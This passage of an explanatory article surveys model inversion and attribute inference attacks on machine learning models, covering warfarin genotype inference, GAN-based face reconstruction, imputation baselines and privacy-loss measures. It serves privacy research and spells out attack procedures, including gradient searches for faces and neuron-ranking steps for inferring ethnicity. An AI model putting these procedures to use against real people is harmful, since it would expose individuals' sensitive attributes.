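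The new attacks look much stronger on marriage, but their guesses closely follow income. The attacker with confidence scores guessed "married" for 99 per cent of the people who earned more than $50,000 and "single" for 99 per cent of the rest. Mehnaz and colleagues also attacked a neural network trained on the same data, where the label-only attack made exactly as many correct and incorrect guesses of each kind as the rule "married if income is above $50,000, otherwise single". That rule is right for 70 per cent of people. The attacker's own classifier used only income.

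This explains why the label-only attack on the tree hardly weakened when Mehnaz and colleagues hid nine of the other attributes from the attacker, who still knew the person's income. They also found that the label-only attack on the neural network was right for 86 per cent of women and 62 per cent of men, a difference they call "disparate vulnerability". If the attack amounts to a rule about income, this difference reflects how closely income is related to marriage in each group.

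Anyone with a census table could discover that rule without querying a model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) found that black-box attacks rarely reveal anything an attacker couldn't learn without the model.

The attacks work best on a model that has memorised its training data. Mehnaz and colleagues also tried to infer which of four age groups people in the steak survey belonged to. The attacker with confidence scores was right for 47 per cent of people, while always guessing the largest group would be right for 28 per cent. The label-only attacker was right about 72 of the 75 people whose steak preference the tree predicted correctly with only one age group. But this tree predicted the steak preferences of its own training records with 96 per cent accuracy, far more than age, income and smoking habits could plausibly explain. The sample was too small for Mehnaz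 and colleagues to leave some people out of the training data, so nobody knows how well the attack would work on people the model wasn't trained on.

On the two larger datasets, they did leave some people out of the training data, and found the attacks equally effective on members and non-members. This is the opposite of the 2015 result with leaf counts, but is consistent with the information each attack used. The link between income and marriage holds for the whole population, while the leaf counts describe the people in the training data.

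### From a name to a face

All these attacks try every possible value of the sensitive attribute. That works for a yes-or-no answer or three genotypes, but not for a photograph. The images in the 2015 face experiments had 10,304 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and no attacker could try all the combinations.

A face recognition model takes in a photograph and returns a confidence score for each person it knows. Fredrikson and colleagues turned the attack into a search for the image with the highest score for the victim. They define the cost of an image x as

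c(x) = 1 − f_victim(x)

where f_victim(x) is the model's confidence that x shows the victim. The attacker starts with a blank image. At each step he computes the gradient ∇c(x) and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the cost:

x_new = x − λ·∇c(x)

The attacker uses a step size λ of 0.1. He stops after 5,000 steps, or earlier if 100 steps bring no improvement, and keeps the best image found.

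The experiment used a database from AT&T Laboratories Cambridge with ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. Fredrikson and colleagues used seven photographs of each person for training and three for validation. They trained three models. The simplest, softmax regression, computes each person's score from a weighted sum of the pixels. The second was a neural network with one hidden layer between the pixels and the scores, and the third had two.

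The researchers hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the reconstructions. Each worker saw a reconstruction and five real photographs, and either picked the photograph of the same person or answered that there was none. The victim was among the five in 80 per cent of the tasks. Random guessing among the six answers would be right about 17 per cent of the time. For the softmax model, workers answered correctly in about 75 per cent of tasks, and when the victim was present, they identified the victim up to 87 per cent of the time. The best workers came close to 95 per cent.

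The two networks with hidden layers recognised faces better than the softmax model, but the reconstructions from them were worse. The softmax model misidentified 7.5 per cent of validation photographs and produced reconstructions with sharp features, while the model with two hidden layers misidentified only 3.3 per cent and produced blurred ones. Workers still did at least twice as well as chance on all three models.

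This attack needs the gradient, which a white-box attacker can compute directly. A black-box attacker can estimate it by changing one pixel at a time and watching the confidence score, but each step takes about 20,000 queries. Fredrikson and colleagues found this practical for the softmax model. For the other two, they calculated that recovering one face would take 50 to 80 days.

### Why deep networks needed an image generator

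Modern face recognition uses networks with dozens or hundreds of layers, and the pixel search fails on them. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, give two reasons. First, a deep network's confidence doesn't rise smoothly towards one best image, so a search by small steps gets stuck where every small change lowers the confidence, even though other images would score much higher. Second, almost all possible images look like nothing recognizable. A network trained only on faces can give a high score to a pattern of noise, and nothing in the 2015 cost function steers the search away from such patterns.

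Their solution, presented at a computer vision conference in 2020, was to search only among images that look like faces. They used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image. The discriminator D scores how real an image looks. G learns to produce images that score well, while D learns to tell them from real photographs.

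The attacker trains both on public photographs, which don't have to include the victim. He then leaves the generator as it is and looks for the latent vector that minimises

L(z) = −D(G(z)) − λ·log C_victim(G(z))

C_victim is the target model's confidence that the image shows the victim. The first term penalises images that don't look real, and the second penalises images for which this confidence is low. Zhang, Jia and colleagues set λ to 100 to weight the second term heavily. They started from five random latent vectors, took 1,500 gradient steps from each, and kept the result with the lowest second term.

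The objective has the same structure as the warfarin formula, on a logarithmic scale. The public photographs replace the published genotype frequencies, and the model's confidence in the name replaces the fit to the dose.

For faces, Zhang, Jia and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. They divided it by person, so nobody appeared in both the public and private parts. The generator therefore couldn't have memorised a victim's face, and any detail specific to the victim had to come from the target model. By their measure, the attack on a leading face recognition model improved identification accuracy by about 75 per cent over earlier work.

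Most later attacks on faces keep this design and improve its parts. PPA, from 2022, uses a ready-made generator of high-resolution faces. The attacker draws many random latent vectors, starts from those with the highest confidence scores, and then keeps only the final images whose scores stay high when cropped or distorted. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that looks for a range of images for each class instead of a single best one. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla and colleagues, 2022) describes one that uses only the model's predicted labels, not its confidence scores. The attacker checks the labels the model gives to points on a sphere around the current candidate, and uses them to estimate the direction of the centre of the victim's class. Kahla and colleagues reported results comparable to those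 of a white-box attack.

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that all of these attacks work only as well as the generator does, and only if its images resemble the private data.

### A typical image or a training photograph?

The objective above rewards an image that looks real and that the model attributes to the victim. It doesn't refer to any training photograph, and many different images can satisfy it, yet papers often say that these attacks reconstruct private training data. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the goal more modestly, as producing images "semantically similar to the class identities". Mehnaz and colleagues call this kind of attack "typical instance reconstruction" and note that it can succeed without coming close to any particular training image.

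The tests measure whether a reconstruction resembles the person, not whether it reproduces a training photograph. In 2015, workers compared the reconstructions with photographs from the validation set, which weren't used in training. A generator also has to fill in whatever the target model ignores. If a face recognition model has learned to disregard lighting and background, those parts of the reconstruction come from the public photographs used to train the generator.

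The distinction may matter little to someone whose face is reconstructed, because they are recognisable either way. It matters more when a class contains many people. Zhang, Jia and colleagues also attacked a model that diagnoses diseases from chest X-rays, and even a perfect reconstruction from that model would show only a typical case of the disease.

### How often does the face match?

Hiring people to compare thousands of faces is expensive, so almost all work since 2020 has used an automatic test introduced by Zhang, Jia and colleagues. Researchers train a second classifier on the same private photographs and count a reconstruction as a success if this classifier also identifies it as the victim. Papers on recent attacks report success rates above 90 per cent by this measure.

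Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that many of these successes look nothing like the victim. They attribute this to *adversarial examples*, inputs tuned until a model misclassifies them. An attacker who raises a model's confidence step by step may end up with such an image instead of a likeness, because the same procedure produces both. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others trained on the same data for the same task, as the second classifier was.

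They tested this by giving the second classifier reconstructions that didn't resemble the victim. In one set-up, it still labelled 89 per cent of them as the victim. For comparison, they randomly assigned a victim to each of a set of ordinary photographs of strangers, and the classifier labelled fewer than 1 per cent as that victim. In another set-up, the figures were 98 and 0 per cent. Partial likeness could explain some of the difference, since a failed reconstruction may still have the victim's hair or face shape, but it would have to be common to explain a gap this large.

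Ho and colleagues replaced the second classifier with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model from Google that can interpret images. They showed it each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the victim and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. On real photographs, it answered "yes" for 94 per cent of pairs that showed the same person and 4 per cent of pairs that didn't. They then re-scored 27 set-ups from earlier studies, including four set-ups with defended models. The table gives some of the results for undefended models, in per cent. FaceScrub is another collection of celebrity photographs, FFHQ contains faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and MetFaces contains faces from works of art.

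| Attack | Private photographs | Generator's images | Standard success rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4 | 28.4 |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9 | 34.5 |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5 | 1.6 |
| PLGMI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7 | 73.7 |
| PLGMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7 | 48.5 |
| LOMMA | CelebA | CelebA | 90.1 | 79.9 |
| KEDMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 42.5 | 38.1 |

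LOMMA's 79.9 per cent was the highest corrected rate in any set-up. The correction was largest for the attacks on FaceScrub, which lost about two-thirds or more of their reported success, and small for KEDMI, an older and weaker attack.

The corrected rates also confirm that the attacks depend heavily on the generator. PLGMI does far better with a generator trained on other CelebA photographs than with one trained on FFHQ. With a generator trained on works of art, the attack almost never produces the victim's face, yet the standard test counts nearly three-quarters of the attempts as successes.

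In some cases the standard test does not separate successful reconstructions from failed ones. When PLGMI used CelebA for both purposes, the second classifier accepted 98.5 per cent of the reconstructions that Gemini classified as the victim and 99.5 per cent of those it did not. The test can also rank models wrongly. It showed PPA succeeding 12 points less often against the MaxViT network than against ResNet-18, but the corrected success rate was slightly higher for MaxViT. Ho and colleagues also found many false positives for Kahla and colleagues' label-only attack, which weakens the claim that it rivals white-box attacks.

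The corrected rates also contain errors. Ho and colleagues asked four people to judge each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95 per cent of the images these people accepted, but also 23 per cent of those they rejected. The true rates may therefore be lower still, especially for the weaker attacks. The better attacks still produce a recognisable face far more often than chance would explain.

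*Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for PPA and for PPDG, a 2024 attack that also adjusts the generator to the target model as it runs. Both attacks had white-box access. By the standard test, PPA succeeded against undefended models 86 to 90 per cent of the time on FaceScrub and 65 to 73 per cent on CelebA. PPDG succeeded 87 to 96 per cent of the time on FaceScrub and 71 to 78 per cent on CelebA.

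Zhang, Lan and colleagues didn't apply the corrected test, but Ho and colleagues re-scored a set-up that closely matches one of theirs. Both groups ran PPA on a ResNet-152 network trained on FaceScrub, with standard success rates of 86 and 87 per cent. Ho and colleagues' rate fell to 30 per cent under the corrected test. They didn't re-score PPDG, so it is unknown how often its faces really resemble the victim.

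## How much of the attacker's success is owed to the model?

In the invented dose example, the attacker's accuracy rose from 35 to 64 per cent with the model. Attributing all 29 percentage points to the model assumes that he otherwise knows nothing about the patient beyond the population she comes from. If he knows her ancestry, he can often do much better than 35 per cent without the model.

Suppose that among people of the patient's ancestry, 5 per cent have no copy of the variant, 25 per cent have one and 70 per cent have two. An attacker without the model guesses two copies for everyone and is right 70 per cent of the time. He is predicting a missing attribute from known ones, which statisticians call *imputation*. The table shows what happens when he also uses the model and the patient's dose of 18 mg.

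| Copies of the variant | Probability from ancestry | Fit to 18 mg | Fit × ancestry | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.682 | 0.171 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.932 | 0.652 | 0.79 |

He is now 79 per cent sure instead of 70, but his guess is the same. The dose changes his guess only if it is above about 27 mg, as it is for one patient in five. Among 100 patients of this ancestry, using the model leads him to correct about 11 wrong guesses and change about 5 right ones to wrong ones. His accuracy therefore rises from 70 to 76 per cent, a *gain over imputation* of 6 points. This gain is much smaller than before, although the model is equally accurate.

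### Earlier attacks against an imputer

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans made this comparison on real data. Their imputation adversary knows a person's other attributes v and guesses the value t of the sensitive attribute that maximizes Pr[t | v]. The adversary estimates these probabilities with a neural network trained on his own records, which come from the same population as the target model's training data but aren't in it.

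"Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?" introduced two large datasets. The first has 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals, and the model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The second has 1,676,013 records from the US Census Bureau's 2019 data, and the model predicts whether someone earns more than $90,000 a year. Each model was a neural network with two hidden layers, trained on 50,000 records.

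The table shows the percentage of people whose attribute each method inferred correctly. The attack by Yeom and colleagues tries each possible value and picks the most common one that passes a membership test. The last row shows Jayaraman and Evans's own black-box attack, which multiplies the imputer's probability for each value by the model's confidence in the person's true label.

| Method | Census: gender | Census: race | Hospital: gender | Hospital: ethnicity |
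|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value for everyone | 52 | 78 | 62 | 72 |
| Imputation | 59 | 82 | 66 | 72 |
| Yeom and colleagues | 57 | 65 | 57 | 58 |
| Mehnaz and colleagues, confidence scores | 63 | 6 | 59 | 60 |
| Confidence × imputation | 64 | 83 | 68 | 74 |

The two earlier attacks usually did worse than guessing the same value for everyone. Mehnaz and colleagues' attack inferred race correctly for only 6 per cent of people, because it ignores how common each of the seven values is. Jayaraman and Evans concluded that black-box attacks add no significant risk beyond imputation.

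The combined attack beat imputation in all four columns, by 1 to 5 points, and Mehnaz and colleagues' attack beat it by 4 points on gender in the census data. Some of this lead may come from the label. The attackers know whether the person earns more than $90,000, while Jayaraman and Evans's imputation adversary uses only the other attributes. An imputer who also knew the label might do as well without access to the target model.

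### Picking out a hundred people

Average accuracy is a poor guide to harm when the sensitive value is rare, because an attacker who can confidently identify a few people with that value may do real damage even if he guesses poorly for everyone else. Jayaraman and Evans therefore had each attacker rank 10,000 members by how likely they were to have the sensitive value, and measured his precision on the top 100. The value was Hispanic ethnicity in the hospital data, where 28 per cent of patients had it, and Asian race in the census data, where 6 per cent did. Picking people at random would give a precision of 0.28 and 0.06 respectively.

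The black-box attacker sets each candidate's ethnicity to Hispanic and ranks the candidates by the model's confidence in their true label. The white-box attacker looks inside the network instead:

1. He takes records whose ethnicity he knows and changes every non-Hispanic record to Hispanic.
2. He runs all the records through the model and notes how strongly each neuron responds.
3. He finds the ten neurons whose responses correlate best with the person's real ethnicity.
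4. He runs each candidate through the model, again marked as Hispanic, and ranks the candidates by a weighted average of those ten neurons.

After step 1, every record has the same stated ethnicity, so a neuron that still separates the two groups must be responding to other attributes associated with ethnicity. The correlations were modest, at 0.39 for the best neuron and above 0.27 on average for the top ten.

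Both attackers can also use a small decision tree to combine their scores with the imputer's. The table shows the precision of each method when the attacker has 5,000, 500 or 50 records of his own.

| Attacker | Hospital: 5,000 | 500 | 50 | Census: 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Black-box alone | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
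| Black-box with imputation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| White-box alone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| White-box with imputation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

With 5,000 records, the attacker hardly needs the model. The white-box attack's lead, 0.64 to 0.62, is smaller than the variation between runs. The black-box attack alone is no better than picking people at random, and the decision tree that combined it with imputation made almost no use of the model's confidence.

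When the attacker has only 50 hospital records, imputation falls to 0.24, while the combined white-box attack still reaches 0.50. The network has already learned from 50,000 patients which attributes go with ethnicity, so the attacker needs his own records only to find the neurons that reflect this. The model also helps when the attacker's records are unrepresentative. When his 5,000 records came only from the smallest hospitals, which have fewer Hispanic patients, imputation scored 0.44 and the white-box attack 0.49.

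The imputer in these tests was weak, however. Its score of 0.24 is worse than picking at random, and on the census data it did worse with 500 records than with 50. More data should not hurt, so the neural network probably trained badly on small samples, and a simpler method might have done better. With 50 hospital records, the combined white-box attack still beats random picking by 22 points. The combined black-box attack beats it by only 5, which is close to the variation between runs.

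Even the attacker with 5,000 records learned something new from the model about a few people. On average, 76 of the 10,000 hospital candidates were predicted to be non-Hispanic by the imputer but scored very high on the white-box attack, and 39 of them were Hispanic. Without the model, the attacker would have classified those 39 as non-Hispanic.

### Learning about the population from the model

Jayaraman and Evans's black-box attacker uses the model only to test guesses about particular people. A black-box attacker can also submit made-up records to learn how attributes are related in the population, then use those relationships for imputation. *Correlation Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Creţu, Guépin and de Montjoye, 2021) showed how to recover the correlation between two of a model's inputs.

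Their attacker knows the marginal distributions and how strongly each input correlates with the output. This already limits the answer. If the two inputs have correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂ with the output, their correlation with each other must lie in the range

ρ₁ρ₂ ± √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²))

If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both 0.9, the unknown correlation is between 0.62 and 1. If they are both 0.1, it can be almost anything. Creţu and colleagues use this range for a baseline they call the "model-less" attack, which divides the scale from −1 to 1 into equal bands and guesses the band that covers the largest part of the possible range.

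The attacker with black-box access generates thousands of synthetic datasets that agree with what he knows but differ in the unknown correlation. He trains a model on each one, submits the same 100 synthetic records to all of them, and trains a classifier to predict the correlation from the models' confidence scores. Then he submits those 100 records to the target model and applies the classifier to its scores. He needs no real records, but he has to know the target model's design and how its developers trained it.

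Creţu and colleagues tested this on data about footballers, US communities and molecules, using models with only three inputs each. With five bands, the model-less attack was right 28 to 29 per cent of the time, compared with 71 to 79 per cent for the attack on logistic regression models and 42 to 61 per cent for the attack on small neural networks. In tests on synthetic data with three bands, the accuracy of the attack on logistic regression fell from 96 per cent with two inputs to 58 per cent with nine. With nine inputs, the model-less attack was right about 49 per cent of the time.

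They then used the extracted correlations to infer the footballers' sensitive attribute. The attacker generates synthetic players with these correlations, finds those who resemble the target, and averages their values of the sensitive attribute. This attack placed the target in the correct third of the range 49.8 per cent of the time. The same procedure scored 41.8 per cent without the extracted correlations, so they added 8 percentage points. The attack by Mehnaz and colleagues scored 46.5 per cent, and Fredrikson's scored 38.4 per cent.

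This result is compatible with the failure of Jayaraman and Evans's black-box attack. Their attacker either already had a sample of the population or queried the model only about individual candidates, whereas Creţu and colleagues' attacker had no sample and used the model to make up for the lack of one.

### Two different subtractions

Jayaraman and Evans also tested whether their white-box attack depended on the candidates' own records being in the training data. They retrained the model without the 39 or so Hispanic patients whom only the white-box attack had identified. About 23 of those patients remained just as exposed, and about 11 others became newly exposed. The attack also still worked when the model was trained with differential privacy. They concluded that the model was revealing facts about the population, not about the people in its training data.

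This test looks for a member gap, which is not the same thing as a gain over imputation. If imputation works equally well on members and non-members, the two are related as follows:

(success on members − imputation) = (success on non-members − imputation) + (success on members − success on non-members)

The left side is the gain over imputation for members. The first term on the right is what the attacker learns from the model about everybody, and the second is the member gap. An attack can have a large gain and no member gap, as the white-box attack did when the attacker had few records.

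### Was the warfarin gain 22 points or 3?

Francis and Wagner (2025) argue in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* that Fredrikson and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion from the warfarin experiment. They say the attack's success on the validation patients was a better baseline than guessing the most common genotype, and that using it reduces the gain from 22 points to 3.

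One argument is that releasing a dataset can't violate the privacy of someone who isn't in it. Suppose 98 per cent of construction workers are men, and an attacker infers from a dataset of professions that a construction worker is male. The attacker will nearly always be right, but would be just as accurate about a construction worker outside the dataset. Compared with a coin toss, this harmless inference looks like a serious leak, and the owner may withhold useful data for no reason.

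The 3 points are a fair reading of the 2014 results, although the paper's introduction gives the difference as 4. But the attacker used the dosing model on the validation patients too, so subtracting his success on them removes everything he learned from the model about warfarin patients in general. In terms of the equation above, the 22 points split into roughly 19 that he could also gain on non-members and 3 that depended on membership. The 3 points measure what a patient risked by letting the consortium use her record, not what she risked from the publication of the model. Fredrikson and colleagues themselves reported the difference as a leak specifically about the patients in the training group.

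The 22 points are also the wrong measure of the model's contribution, because the attacker could have guessed the genotype from the patient's race. From the gene frequencies that Cross and colleagues report, each group's most common VKORC1 genotype should occur in about 85 per cent of Asian patients, 76 per cent of African-American patients and 48 per cent of white patients. For any mix of these three groups that matches the study's overall genotype frequencies, guessing from race alone would be right at least 60 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the attack. This calculation is rough, since the study's patients may have differed from the populations behind those frequencies, but it suggests that an attacker could have done about as well without the model by using published gene frequencies.

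The model could still help an attacker who combined it with race, though the 2014 study did not test this. For the 60-year-old white man from the earlier example, race alone gives the attacker a 48 per cent chance of being right. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 8 mg, adding the model and the man's dose raises this to about 65 per cent. For an Asian man of the same age and build, the chance rises only from 85 to about 86 per cent. The model helps most when ancestry is a poor predictor of the gene.

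Francis and Wagner propose an even stricter measure, designed for anonymised tables. Its baseline is the best predictor that anyone can train on the original data without the target's record. The closest equivalent in the warfarin study is the "ideal" classifier, which was about 5 points more accurate than the attack, so the attack would show no privacy loss by this measure. Jayaraman and Evans's attacker with 50 hospital records would probably show none either, since the attacker's precision of 0.50 is below the 0.62 of an imputer with 5,000 records.

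Francis and Wagner accept that no real attacker would have the original data, but they want a baseline that would be harmless even if one did. This baseline suits a data owner who has to decide whether a release exposes the people in it. By design, it cannot measure what an attacker who knew little about the population beforehand learns from the release.

### Attackers who guess only when they are sure

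Francis and Wagner also complain that most studies report accuracy over all targets, although an attacker can choose when to guess. In the invented dose example with the original marginals, the attacker's accuracy rises from 64 to 88 per cent if he guesses only for the 9 per cent of patients who take less than 10 mg a week.

Attacks on real data often yield high-confidence inferences about only a small share of people, a result that an average over everyone would hide. Francis and Wagner cite an attack on Netflix ratings that identified 2 of 50 targets with very high confidence, and one on an online-course dataset that did so for 3 of 135. The US Census Bureau found that an attacker could infer race and ethnicity from its published tables with 95 per cent precision, but only for 0.3 per cent of the population.

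They therefore measure recall as well as precision. By recall they mean the share of targets for whom the attacker makes a guess at all, which is not the usual definition used for the survey attacks. They combine precision P and recall R into one score:

score = P × (1 − (log R / log R_min)³)

R_min is the recall below which precision is treated as irrelevant, with a suggested value of one in 10,000. If the attacker guesses for everyone, the score equals his precision. If he guesses for one person in 100, it is 88 per cent of his precision, and for one in 1,000 it is 58 per cent. Precision counts for more than recall because an attacker who is certain about a tenth of the people is far more dangerous than one who guesses about everyone and is right a tenth of the time.

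The final measure takes the best score that the attack and the baseline can each reach, and compares them:

loss = (attack score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score)

This is the share of the remaining uncertainty that the attack removes. In the ancestry example, where the attacker guesses for every patient, it is (0.76 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.2. Francis and Wagner consider anything below 0.5 safe to release. They admit that there is no evidence for setting such a threshold, because they know of no malicious attack on anonymised data outside research and journalism.

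Francis and Wagner tested their measure on nine datasets anonymised by swapping values between records. When they swapped 80 per cent of the values, every attack was safe by both their measure and the older one. When they swapped only 20 per cent, about a quarter of 8,883 attacks were risky by their measure but safe by the older one. For about 17 per cent of the attacks, ignoring recall was enough to change the rating from risky to safe. Francis and Wagner count all these disagreements as errors by the older measure, but they judge it only by their own standard. The Netflix and census examples are better evidence for considering recall, because in those the attacker could tell which of his guesses to trust.

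### Imputation from released tables

The same problem of attribution arises when an organisation publishes an altered or artificial version of its data instead of a model. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, studied attackers who know a few facts about a person, such as age, sex and education, and use a released table to fill in the rest. They call imputation the "cooperative twin" of this attack, since a statistician can restore values the data owner lost with the same method an attacker uses to infer values the owner withheld. MissForest, a widely used imputation program, is essentially their random-forest attack, and they conclude that any better imputation method is also a better attack.

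To find out whether a success came from patterns in the population or from a copied record, they ran the same attacks on people in the original data and on others from the same population. The table shows how well the attacks inferred whether someone in a US census dataset has a high income. The score weights the rarer answer more heavily, so giving everyone the same answer scores 50.

| How the owner produced the release | Members | Non-members | Member gap |
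|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression (removes records with rare combinations) | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM (artificial records from a diffusion model) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop (artificial records, built one attribute at a time) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| CTGAN (artificial records from a generative adversarial network) | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |

The first three releases expose non-members almost equally, at about 22 points above the constant guess, but differ greatly in what they reveal about members. Cell suppression leaves many original records intact for the attacker to look up, and TabDDPM appears to have memorised some of its training records. An attacker can infer far more about anyone's income from the Synthpop release than from the CTGAN release, but the member gap alone makes Synthpop look nearly as safe.

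Golob and colleagues argue that the success rate and the member gap cannot replace each other, because what an attacker learns about a person can harm her whether or not she was in the data. Neither figure measures how well the attacker would do with only his own sample of census records, so some of the 22 points may come from facts about income that he could have learned without the release.

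## Which properties of a model make its inputs easy to infer?

Theorists of model inversion are divided in the same way as the experimenters. Some ask what the model adds to an attacker's knowledge and study how much its output depends on the sensitive attribute, while others measure how much better an attack works on people in the training data than on people outside it, and study overfitting.

### Two attackers, one with the model

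Wu and colleagues adapted a method from cryptography. They imagine a game in two worlds:

1. Chance picks a record from the training set.
2. The attacker receives some facts about that record.
3. In the first world he can query the model, and in the second he can't.
4. He guesses the sensitive attribute.

The model's leakage is the difference between the two success rates. It is at most ε if, for every strategy in the first world, some strategy in the second comes within ε of its success rate. Both attackers have unlimited computing power.

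The rules allow the two attackers to receive different facts. When Wu and colleagues restate the warfarin attack as a game, the first attacker gets the patient's other attributes, the marginals and her dose, while the second gets only the attributes and the marginals. The difference in their success therefore reflects both the model and the dose. Someone who knew the dose and some pharmacology could guess without the model that a patient on very little warfarin probably carries the A variant, but in this comparison that inference would be counted as part of the model's contribution.

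The game has other limits, some of which Wu and colleagues list. It covers a single organisation, so it doesn't account for someone else collecting similar data, training a similar model and making the same inferences. It also averages only over the training set. They chose this because nobody knows the true population distribution, and because a model is supposed to convey something about each individual, so success on one person is a poor test. But an average over members can't show how much of the leakage also affects non-members.

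### Influence

The earlier formula for a model with yes-or-no inputs, 1/2 + I/2, comes from a simple case of this game. In that case, an attacker without the model can only toss a coin, so the gain is I/2. I is the chance that flipping the attribute changes the output. Wu and colleagues call it the attribute's *influence*, a term from the mathematics of yes-or-no functions.

The exclusive-or function outputs "yes" if an odd number of its inputs are "yes". Flipping any input changes the output, so every input has an influence of 1 and the attacker is always right, however many inputs there are. The AND of three inputs is "yes" only if all three are. Flipping one changes the output only if the other two are both "yes", which happens a quarter of the time, so the attacker is right 62.5 per cent of the time. In a majority vote among 101 inputs, flipping one changes the output only if the other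 100 split evenly. That happens about 8 per cent of the time, so the attacker is right 54 per cent of the time.

The formula for influence depends only on the function the model computes and doesn't include the training data or training algorithm. A model can therefore fit members and non-members of its training set equally well and still reveal an input completely. Wu and colleagues suggest that an owner could estimate such a figure before publication to decide which parts of a model are safe to release.

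The formula assumes that the inputs are independent and evenly split. Real attributes are neither, and an attacker can often guess them correctly much more than half the time by imputation alone. Influence still measures how much the output depends on the attribute, but not how much the attacker gains from seeing the output.

### When the attacker's other facts are wrong

Attackers seldom know all of a person's other attributes correctly. In an exclusive-or of 21 inputs, suppose the attacker wants one and has a value for each of the other 20, but each value is wrong 5 per cent of the time. He combines his 20 values with the output to calculate the missing one. A single error reverses his answer and a second error reverses it back, so he is right only if he has made an even number of errors. The probability of that is

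1/2 + (1 − 2 × 0.05)²⁰ / 2 = 1/2 + 0.9²⁰ / 2 ≈ 0.56

The attacker's success falls from 100 to 56 per cent, although on average only one of the 20 known inputs is wrong. With five known inputs, it would fall only to 80 per cent. Wu and colleagues call this effect "invertibility interference". They proved that it affects their attack on any model in which several inputs have an influence of 1, and that the attacker's gain shrinks exponentially with the number of such inputs.

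With the AND of three inputs, by contrast, an attacker can ignore the other inputs and guess that the target input equals the output. The output is "yes" one time in eight, and his guess is then certainly right. The rest of the time he guesses "no" and is right in four cases out of seven. His overall accuracy is 62.5 per cent, the same as he could achieve with perfect knowledge of the other two inputs, so errors in that knowledge do not reduce it.

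Copying the output works equally well on any model in which changing an input from "no" to "yes" never changes the output from "yes" to "no". In such a model, any change to an input that affects the output moves it in the same direction. Medical scores that add up points for risk factors and compare the total with a cut-off work this way. The exclusive-or is an extreme case, and its sensitivity to noise gives little reason to think that the inputs of models like these are hard to infer.

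### Overfitting and the member gap

Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Overfitting*, an early version of *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, started from a different game. Chance draws a person either from the training set or from the whole population, and the attacker tries to infer her sensitive attribute with the model's help. His *attribute advantage* is

Pr[he is right, given a member] − Pr[he is right, given someone from the population]

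This is the member gap. Yeom and colleagues also considered comparing the attacker with one who has no model. They rejected this comparison because it would make a more accurate model seem to leak more even if the model had learned only a general trend, and they attribute inferences from such trends to the population, not the model.

Their objection applies to the warfarin study, where the attacker without the model knew only marginals. It is weaker against their alternative, in which the attacker without the model knows the entire population distribution and uses it optimally. A model that had learned only general trends couldn't help anyone do better than that attacker.

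Their main theorem about attribute inference combines overfitting with influence. Suppose the sensitive attribute has two equally common values, and switching between them changes the predicted dose by τ mg. For a regression, Yeom and colleagues use this change as the measure of influence, in place of the probability used for yes-or-no models. The model's errors follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation σ_S for members and σ_D for the population. The attacker picks the value whose prediction is closer to the person's real dose, and is wrong only if the model's error exceeds τ/2 in the direction of the other value. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. His advantage is

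Φ(τ / 2σ_S) − Φ(τ / 2σ_D)

If the model doesn't overfit, σ_S equals σ_D and the advantage is zero. The table gives an example of a model that does overfit, with invented standard deviations of 4 mg for members and 8 mg for the population.

| Change in predicted dose (τ) | Right about members (%) | Right about the population (%) | Member gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mg | 59.9 | 55.0 | 4.9 |
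| 10 mg | 89.4 | 73.4 | 16.0 |
| 40 mg | 100.0 | 99.4 | 0.6 |

Overfitting matters most when the attribute has an intermediate influence on the prediction. If the attribute hardly changes the prediction, the attacker learns little about anybody. If it changes the prediction a great deal, the attacker can infer it for nearly everyone, and the member gap almost vanishes. The model in the last row therefore scores close to zero on this measure, even though it reveals the attribute for practically the whole population.

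The measure can also fall when the attacker improves. In one experiment on the warfarin data, Yeom and colleagues told the attacker whether each patient was a member, so that he could use the right error distribution for that patient. For CYP2C9, his success rose on non-members and stayed the same on members, so his advantage shrank.

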